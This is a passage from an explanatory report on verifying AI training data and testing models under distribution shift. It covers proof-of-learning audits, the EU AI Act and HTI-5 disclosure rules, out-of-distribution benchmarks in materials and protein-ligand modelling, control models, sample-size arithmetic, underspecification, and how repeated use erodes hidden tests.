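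Repeating every interval would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier repeats a random sample. If the sample is 20 intervals out of 1,000, a developer who used unlisted data in 100 of the 1,000 would escape detection with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%. A developer who used it in only one interval would escape 98% of the time, and one interval may be long enough to train on a leaked test set.

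The first saved version of the model needs its own check, because a developer could secretly train a model on other data and present the result as the starting point. Choi and colleagues have the developer commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. If those choices include the initial weights, the verifier can recreate the starting point.

Choi and colleagues also use the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting items it has just trained on. A verifier can look for this temporary improvement in the saved versions of the model. It should be absent for items that the developer listed but never used. Finding unlisted data is harder because the verifier has to know which items to try, but testers can try their own test items. In experiments, the procedures caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including all the known attacks on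 proof of learning.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that the procedure doesn't work when developers don't know all the data beforehand, as in reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own data by trial and error. The paper also notes that the verifier has to see the training data, the weights and the code. A "membership inference attack" doesn't need this access, because it guesses from a finished model's answers whether the model trained on an item, but it gives weaker evidence. Showing that a developer did not use a given dataset remains an open problem.

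Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true and reveal nothing else, might remove the need to show the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to the data and the weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask for the result of any calculation on them. In principle, the auditor could ask for the near-copy rate L(τ), though the testers would still need a way to hide their items from the developer, who runs the calculation. The survey presents proofs of this kind as prototypes.

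*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model:

1. The developer commits to the data with a Merkle tree or similar structure, and to the starting weights.
2. A procedure that the verifier can check draws the items for each training step.
3. The developer proves that each step used permitted items and calculated the change in the weights correctly.
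4. A program folds these proofs into one short proof.
5. The verifier checks that proof.

The proof covers only the fine-tuning. For the hypothetical sepsis model, it could cover the 50,000 stays but not the notes used to train the text encoder.

None of these methods can show that the entries are factually correct. If a library catalogue gives a journal the wrong year, the hashes still match and the proof is still valid.

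### The law in December 2026

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data used to develop high-risk AI systems. Developers must attend to the data's origin, collection, labelling and cleaning, and to likely biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the setting in which people will use the system. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must describe the training data, its provenance, and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned it. This covers many of the fields in the table above, but it doesn't require hashes or a date for each record.

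These duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to delay them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the standards bodies had missed their deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By then the bodies had published one of the standards for high-risk systems.

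Other parts of the amendment affect what testers will be able to learn:

- Smaller companies may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form.
- The Commission may limit Article 10 and related duties for products such as medical devices where other EU law gives equal protection. It must decide by 2 August 2027.
- Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
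- A company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information it will provide. This could help with inherited weights, and suppliers of open-source general-purpose models are not exempt.

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, have applied since August 2025. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, though they have until August 2027 to do so for models released before the rules applied. The summary names the main collections and describes other sources in general terms, so testers can't search it for individual test questions.

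The United States, by contrast, is abolishing a disclosure requirement. Since January 2025, certified health-record software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to offer its users 31 pieces of information about the tool, called "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a health-AI blog, these include who built and paid for the tool, the population it is meant for, the data it learned from, and how its makers tested it and will monitor it. On 26 October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) issued HTI-5, a final rule that removes the requirement. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from Congress's audit office, gives the rule's main effective date as 28 December 2026, so the 31 attributes are still compulsory in early December.

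ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that the cost discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of the public comments opposed the change. Some commenters said that the cards were mainly for the people who buy and oversee software in hospitals, and the cases here support them. A label definition is useful to the person who has to explain a sudden rise in sepsis alerts, but not to a nurse on a night shift. Nonalgorithmic adds that many decision tools fall outside the FDA's device review.

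ONC did respond to criticism on other points. It had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), but removed 14. From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them in its contract.

### Privacy, trade secrets, copyright and cost

Hospitals can't publish patients' records, and even a detailed description can identify someone with a rare disease at a small site. Imanov and colleagues suggest two packages. The public one holds event logs, hashes and summary statistics, while the hospital keeps the detailed logs and lets auditors see them under agreement. Nestor and colleagues obtained the true years of the Boston records by signing such an agreement. Privacy therefore justifies restricting who sees the record, but not leaving out the dates.

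Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to disclosing some fields of the record than others. A list of every source could show competitors what a company paid for or spent years collecting. A definition of sepsis, a range of dates or a note that two codes mean heart rate reveals very little, and these facts explained most of the hospital failures. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* notes that developers may also hesitate to hand over saved weights, which a verifier has to decrypt before use. The AI Act addresses secrecy concerns by sending the technical documentation to authorities and approved inspection bodies instead of the public, but this may leave a hospital or an independent researcher without access.

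Copyright also gives developers of language and image models a reason to be vague about their training data, since a searchable list would help authors and publishers find their works and sue. Publishing hashes instead offers little protection, because a publisher can hash its own files and look for matches. An auditor who reported only how many test items had near copies in the training data would expose the developer to less risk. But this risk arises partly from how the developer obtained the data, and rights holders have a legitimate interest in finding that out. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* treats checking the use of licensed data as a challenge that may need new legal as well as technical methods.

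The cost is hard to judge. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports the government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings, but that figure covers all the changes in the rule, not just the model cards. Imanov and colleagues acknowledge that adding a history to an existing system can be expensive, and they leave measuring the burden and finding out whether such records improve reviews to future research.

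Most of the effort goes into reconstructing details that nobody recorded at the time. Software can save versions, hashes and settings as it runs, as the medical manufacturers in the AMLAS review wanted, and writing down a label definition takes minutes on the day someone chooses it. A team with little time should begin with the true dates, the label definitions and the code mappings, because these may be impossible to recover after a few years and a change of staff.

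## How to build the test and interpret a failure

With a record of the training data, testers can choose a test that differs from those data in a known way. The earlier cases suggest an order of work, illustrated here with a hypothetical model that warns hospital staff of sepsis:

1. State the requirement. For example, the model must flag at least 75% of the adults who develop sepsis and at most 10% of those who don't.
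2. Choose a shift that users could plausibly meet, such as next year's patients or a new blood analyser.
3. Confirm from the training record that it really is a shift. If half the training patients' blood went through the new analyser, the test covers familiar conditions.
4. Set aside a matched test set from familiar conditions, with the same kinds of patient and the same definition of sepsis, so that only the analyser differs.
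5. Check the labels. Clinicians who can't see the model's output should relabel a sample from both sets.
6. Write down the pass mark, the alert threshold and the number of cases before anyone runs the model. SMIRK's developers, by contrast, defined one limit as 1% and reported the result against 3%.
7. Run the model and raise the severity until it fails. Severity might mean fog density, years since training or the share of missing measurements.
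8. Diagnose the failure by changing one thing at a time.

If the model passes at one level of severity, the testers know only that the breaking point lies somewhere beyond it.

### What the seven cases could establish

| Case | Source of the shift | Control | Training data known? | Conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detector (SMIRK) | New human figures in a simulator | Other figures in the same scenarios, with and without the anomaly detector | Yes | The anomaly detector caused most of the extra misses |
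| Hospital software and coding | New codes for old measurements and diagnoses | The same models with codes grouped or removed | Yes, with true years under agreement | New codes caused much of the fall |
| COVID-19 pandemic | Patients, testing and outcomes, all at once | Mostly earlier patients at the same hospital | Yes for the hospitals' own models, little for Epic's | Ranking mostly held up, but the causes of the falls remain open |
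| Scans and signals | Hospital, device or electrode reference | A classifier trained with source and diagnosis unrelated | Yes, with source labels | How far a classifier relies on the source |
| Weather | Storms stronger than any in training | Equally many other snapshots removed | Yes, by date | FourCastNet needs strong storms in training to forecast them |
| Image models | Drawings absent from training | A random training sample of the same size | Yes for LAION, no for closed models | More than half of CLIP's accuracy on drawings depends on training with drawings |
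| Language models | Questions newer than the training text | Older questions of similar difficulty | Usually only an approximate cut-off date | A drop can reveal memorised questions, but no drop doesn't prove clean training |

The researchers at Southampton and Munich knew exactly which patients their models had trained on, but they couldn't say why performance fell in 2020, because too many things had changed at once. The clearest conclusions came from experiments that changed one thing and kept the rest the same. Those experiments took a lot of computation for the storms but little for the brain recordings, where the researchers retrained only a small classifier.

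### Tests that only look out-of-distribution

A test can use a whole category of data left out of training and still contain little that is new to the model. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests, each time removing one category from the training data and evaluating models on it. A category might be every compound containing magnesium or every crystal with a certain symmetry. The models predicted a material's formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements.

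R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the test set's average. On the Materials Project, a public database, a neural network called ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that left out one element, and boosted decision trees did so in 68%. The training data contained no bonds involving the missing element, but most models describe an element by properties such as its position in the periodic table, and the missing element's properties fall among those of elements in the training data. A language model that received element symbols as plain text didn't have these properties to use, and it did worst in most of these tests.

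To see which test materials were really unfamiliar, the researchers reduced the models' embeddings to two dimensions. They then estimated how densely the training materials surrounded each test material, and counted it as outside the training range if the density was below a threshold.

| Left out of training | Test materials inside the training range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | 76% | Good overall, much worse for the 24% outside |
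| Structures with five or more elements | 92% | Good |
| Oxygen | 13% | R² near 0 outside the range, above 0.9 inside |

An earlier study presented success on structures with five or more elements as a sign of an emergent ability in large models. According to this map, that success mostly required interpolation between familiar materials.

The distinction also affects what developers should do after a failure, because adding more of the same kind of training data can make a model worse on unfamiliar data. When Li and colleagues left hydrogen out of the training set and enlarged it from 10,000 to a million structures, the error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold, although the error on familiar materials kept falling.

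The map is a rough guide, because it comes from the tested model's own embeddings and so isn't fully independent of the model's errors, and because some materials in dense regions still had large errors. A simple split by date can reveal failures that a test that looks more dramatic misses. Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on the 2018 version of the Materials Project could do much worse on compounds added by 2021.

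### Accuracy against similarity to the training data

When a shift has no natural scale like fog density, testers can measure its severity by distance from the training data. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* for models that predict how a ligand, a small molecule such as a drug, sits in a protein. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 protein–ligand structures released after 30 September 2021, the training cut-off of the four models they tested.

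For each structure, they looked for the most similar one in the training data. They scored the similarity from 0 to 100 by multiplying the share of the binding pocket that the two structures have in common by a measure of how much their ligands overlap in shape and chemical features. A prediction counted as a success if the ligand's atoms were typically within 2 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions and its contacts with the protein were accurate.

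All four models did worse as similarity fell. Walters, in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, describes the decline as almost linear and contrasts it with the 80–90% success rates in most studies of such models. AlphaFold3 succeeded on only 23.3% of structures with a similarity below 20, according to Clinical Laboratory International.

A single average over recent structures would have hidden this, because crystallographers often publish structures that closely resemble earlier ones. Every structure in Runs N' Poses was newer than the training data, yet about 75% of the ligands had a similarity above 50. In PoseBusters, a widely used older benchmark, the share was 87%.

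Unfamiliar structures might also be harder for any method. To check, Škrinjar and colleagues tested a conventional docking program, which places ligands by physical rules, and gave it the protein's correct shape and the pocket's location. It did about equally well at every level of similarity to the training data, so the unfamiliar cases were no harder physically. The control isn't perfect, because the AI models had to predict the protein's shape.

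Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this result in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. They tested 489 new ligands of Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold3 placed about 70% of them within 2 Å, and its errors had no meaningful relation to how much a ligand resembled those in the training data.

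But the two studies measured similarity differently. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures, while Runs N' Poses compares how ligands sit in their pockets. Two molecules with different chemical formulas can sit in a pocket in much the same way. All 489 ligands in Kim and colleagues' study bind to one protein, Mac1, and up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 structures were public before the models' training cut-offs, so structures of the pocket were available for training even when the ligand was new. A tester who plots accuracy against similarity needs a measure that captures what the model could have copied, and trying several is safer than relying on one.

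The similarity scores also apply only to a particular training set. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company related to Google DeepMind, announced a model called IsoDDE and reported a 50% success rate on the least similar structures in Runs N' Poses, about twice AlphaFold3's. Those scores compare structures with training data that end in September 2021. If IsoDDE trained on later structures, some of the test structures may have been similar to its training data. The model is proprietary, and Scientific American reports that scientists who develop open tools have to guess how to match it.

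Small samples also make results less certain at the hard end of the scale. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page offers a version of the benchmark with 2,073 structures, of which 477 are in the most similar category and only 76 in the least similar. With 76 cases, a success rate of 23% is uncertain by nearly 10 percentage points either way.

### A control model for the later cases

Suppose a hospital's model, trained on earlier records, has an AUROC of 0.85 on held-out patients from the same years and 0.70 on later patients. The model may have failed to transfer, or the later patients may be harder for any model to rank. To find out which, the hospital trains a control model of the same design on records from other patients in the later period and tests it on the same later patients as the first model.

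| Control's AUROC on later patients | Part of the fall due to harder cases or noisier labels | Part due to failure to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.85 − 0.84 = 0.01 | 0.84 − 0.70 = 0.14 |
| 0.78 | 0.85 − 0.78 = 0.07 | 0.78 − 0.70 = 0.08 |
| 0.72 | 0.85 − 0.72 = 0.13 | 0.72 − 0.70 = 0.02 |

If the control scores 0.84, the later patients are predictable from patterns the old model has not learned, so retraining should help. If it scores 0.72, retraining would gain little, and the hospital should examine the patients and the labels instead.

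This reading assumes that the control was trained as well as the old model. A control trained on a few months of records might score 0.72 only because those records contain too few cases. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2022) found in *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time* that, for COVID-19 records from southwestern Pennsylvania, training on a longer history helped mainly because it included more patients. The old model and the control should therefore be trained on the same number of patients and tuned with equal effort.

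A high score for the control can also mislead if the control merely responds to tests that doctors order once they suspect sepsis, as the Epic model may have done.

When the control scores 0.72, relabelling a sample helps to distinguish noisy labels from hard patients. Arithmetic gives a first idea of whether noise is a plausible explanation. Let a be the share of recorded positive cases that are really negative, and b the share of recorded negatives that are really positive. If the mistakes are unrelated to the model's scores within each true class, then

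measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(true AUROC − 0.5).

Label errors would make a true AUROC of 0.85 appear as 0.72 only if a + b were about 0.37. If nearly all the recorded negatives are correct, that means more than a third of the patients recorded as having sepsis did not have it. Clinicians who relabelled 100 of those patients would then expect to find about 37 mistakes. If they found only five, the patients must be harder to predict from the available measurements.

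### How many cases a verdict needs

A measured sensitivity p from n positive cases has an approximate 95% interval of

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the sepsis model flags 40 of 50 patients with sepsis, its sensitivity is 0.80 ± 0.11, which is too imprecise to show whether it meets a requirement of 0.75. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 takes about 246 patients with sepsis. If 7% of patients develop sepsis, the test needs about 3,500 patients in total.

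The testers can decide in advance how to treat uncertain results. One rule is to pass the model if the whole interval lies above the requirement, fail it if the whole interval lies below, and otherwise collect another batch of a preset size. Without a preset size, they might keep adding patients until they got a lucky result.

AUROC is uncertain as well. With 50 positive and 650 negative cases, a common approximation gives an AUROC of 0.70 a margin of error of about 0.08 either way. A control's score of 0.72 would be indistinguishable from it, while a score of 0.84 would probably reflect a real difference. It is better to estimate the difference directly, because both models are tested on the same patients and an unusually difficult group lowers both scores. Testers can draw patients at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, calculate both scores and the difference between them,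 and do this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of those differences is the confidence interval.

### Equal scores, different models

Two models can perform differently under stress even if they have the same design, training data and score on familiar cases. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They then tested the copies on images from ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

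| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Contrast reduced | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The 50 copies were nearly equal in accuracy on undamaged images, but their accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. If those scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about ten points apart. A copy's accuracy on undamaged images did little to predict its accuracy on damaged ones.

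D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. The training data and method don't determine which of many equally good models will result, so the outcome depends on a chance detail. The problem remained when they took a larger network pretrained on 300 million images and trained 30 copies of it further on ImageNet. Accuracy on low-contrast images was much higher, at 46.2%, but it still varied between copies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points.

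The same pattern appeared in medicine. Ten networks that detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in the seed for their final training. Their scores varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of them had almost the same calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. The new-camera test had 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test, but the smaller sample probably doesn't explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

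Another 15 networks predicted acute kidney injury from the records of US veterans. They differed in their seeds and type of recurrent unit but scored similarly on ordinary test records. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that aren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and spread further apart, so the networks had relied on hospital routine to different degrees.

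Testers have to test the exact model that will go into use, because a pass doesn't carry over to a version retrained with the same code and data. Comparisons between training methods, and between an old model and a control, need several seeds on each side. If the old model scores between 0.66 and 0.75 on later patients across five seeds, a single control score of 0.74 is weak evidence about transfer.

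Disagreement between copies can also warn of failure after release, when nobody yet knows the true outcomes. Pairs of the ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 25% of ordinary images and on 51% of images of the same categories in ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor based on this idea, which samples many slightly different versions of a model's last layer and records how often the most divergent version disagrees with the model on familiar data. The monitor raises an alarm if disagreement on new data is unusually high by comparison. It could miss a shortcut that all the versions share, because they would make the same mistakes.

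### Splitting a fall between inputs and outcomes

Once testers confirm a failure, they need to know what to repair. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) attribute part of the increase in a model's errors to a change in the inputs, P(x), and the rest to a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x).

Let r_train(x) be the model's average loss on training-era records with inputs x, and r_test(x) its average loss on new records with the same inputs. Comparing the two requires inputs that occur in both periods. The method therefore defines a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

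s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the densities of x in training and in the new data. Writing E for an average over the distribution in its subscript, the total increase in loss is

E_test[r_test] − E_train[r_train] = (E_S[r_train] − E_train[r_train]) + E_S[r_test − r_train] + (E_test[r_test] − E_S[r_test]).

The three terms on the right-hand side measure, in order, a shift towards harder but familiar inputs, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and poor results on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

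A made-up example with two age groups shows the calculation.

| | Under 65 | 65 and over | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training patients | 80% | 20% | |
| Share of new patients | 40% | 60% | |
| Share in S | 64% | 36% | |
| Old error rates, training patients | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Old error rates, patients as in S | 10% | 20% | 13.6% |
| New error rates, patients as in S | 15% | 30% | 20.4% |
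| New error rates, new patients | 15% | 30% | 24% |

The error rate rose from 12% to 24%. Of the 12 additional percentage points, 1.6 come from patients who are harder to predict but of a kind common in training, 6.8 from a change in the relation between patients' features and their outcomes, and 3.6 from patients of kinds that were rare in training. Reweighting the old records to match the new ages would not reduce the 6.8 points caused by the changed relation.

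Real records have too many inputs for a table like this. Cai and colleagues instead train a second classifier to tell old records from new ones. With equal numbers of each, they weight each old record by the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new record by the probability that it is old. In the example, a training patient under 65 gets a weight of 1/3 and an older one gets 3/4, which reproduces the shares in S. Averaged over old and new records together, the weight is highest where the classifier can't tell the two apart.

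The method fails when the classifier can tell with certainty whether each record is old or new. This would happen with the raw Boston codes, because records from CareVue and MetaVision have different columns filled in. The two sets would share no inputs on which to compare the old and new relations, so the hospital would have to translate the codes first. When only some groups lack overlap, such as children in a model trained on adults, the method counts their errors in the part for unfamiliar inputs, so nobody can tell whether the relation has changed for them.

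The researchers tried the method on shifts they had built into US census data, so they knew the right answer. The models predicted whether a person had a job.

| Training data | Tested on | Accuracy | Main cause according to the method | Repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, education left out | Maryland | 61% | Changed relation | Add education | 70% |
| Only people up to 25 | All ages | 66% | Unfamiliar inputs | Collect data from all ages | 73% |
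| Too many people up to 25 | All ages | 69% | Changed inputs, with more of the loss on familiar ones | Reweight the existing data | 80% |

People in Maryland are better educated on average, which affects employment, but the model couldn't use education as an input. The relation between the remaining inputs and employment was therefore different in Maryland, although education itself might affect employment in the same way in both states. The formula narrows down the possible causes, but finding the actual one requires the training record.

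It can also explain why a repair failed. Cai and colleagues examined a method that trains a network to give old and new satellite photographs similar embeddings. The loss from changed inputs shrank as intended. But the relation between the embeddings and the correct labels now differed more between old and new images, and accuracy on new images was no better than with ordinary training.

The formula averages a loss over individual records, so it works for error rates and similar measures but can't directly split a fall in AUROC, which compares pairs of patients. The hospital whose AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.70 could use the control model for AUROC and apply this method to the error rate at its alert threshold.

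If results on the parts of the test suggest a cause, the most direct check is to change only that. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation. The testers alter one feature of a record that shouldn't affect the answer and see whether the prediction changes. Swapping the left-right markers on the COVID-19 X-rays was one such test.

### How repeated use wears out a hidden test

Each result from a hidden test tells the developers something, even if they never see a single case. Suppose a model must find 45 of 50 patients with sepsis to pass. A version with a true sensitivity of 0.80 has about a 5% chance of doing so by luck. If the developers submit 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

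1 − 0.952²⁰ ≈ 63%.

Versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower. But the developers would release the version that passed, and its score of 0.90 would be too high. Developers can cause the same problem without intending to cheat if they keep each change that improves the hidden score, because the test gradually becomes internal test data.

A stricter pass mark is a poor remedy. To keep the chance of a lucky pass below 5% over 20 attempts, testers would have to require the model to detect 48 of the 50 patients. A model with a true sensitivity of 0.90 would then pass only about 11% of the time. It is better to limit the number of attempts, report only a pass or a fail, and hold back a separate batch of patients for the final decision. Publishing the number of attempts with the score lets readers judge how much luck may have contributed.

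New training data can also make a test easier, even if nobody has run it before. Škrinjar and colleagues show that a later training cut-off leaves fewer unfamiliar structures in Runs N' Poses, because newly published structures resemble more and more of the test cases. Boltz-2 trained on structures up to June 2023, including more than 25,000 that were not available to its predecessor, Boltz-1. More of the test cases released after that date had a close match in Boltz-2's training data than in Boltz-1's, but Boltz-2 showed no clear improvement on the unfamiliar ones. Its average could therefore rise just because more of the test had become familiar. Testers have to recalculate how similar the test cases are to the training data for every new model and replace those that have become easy, so they need to know each model's training cut-off.
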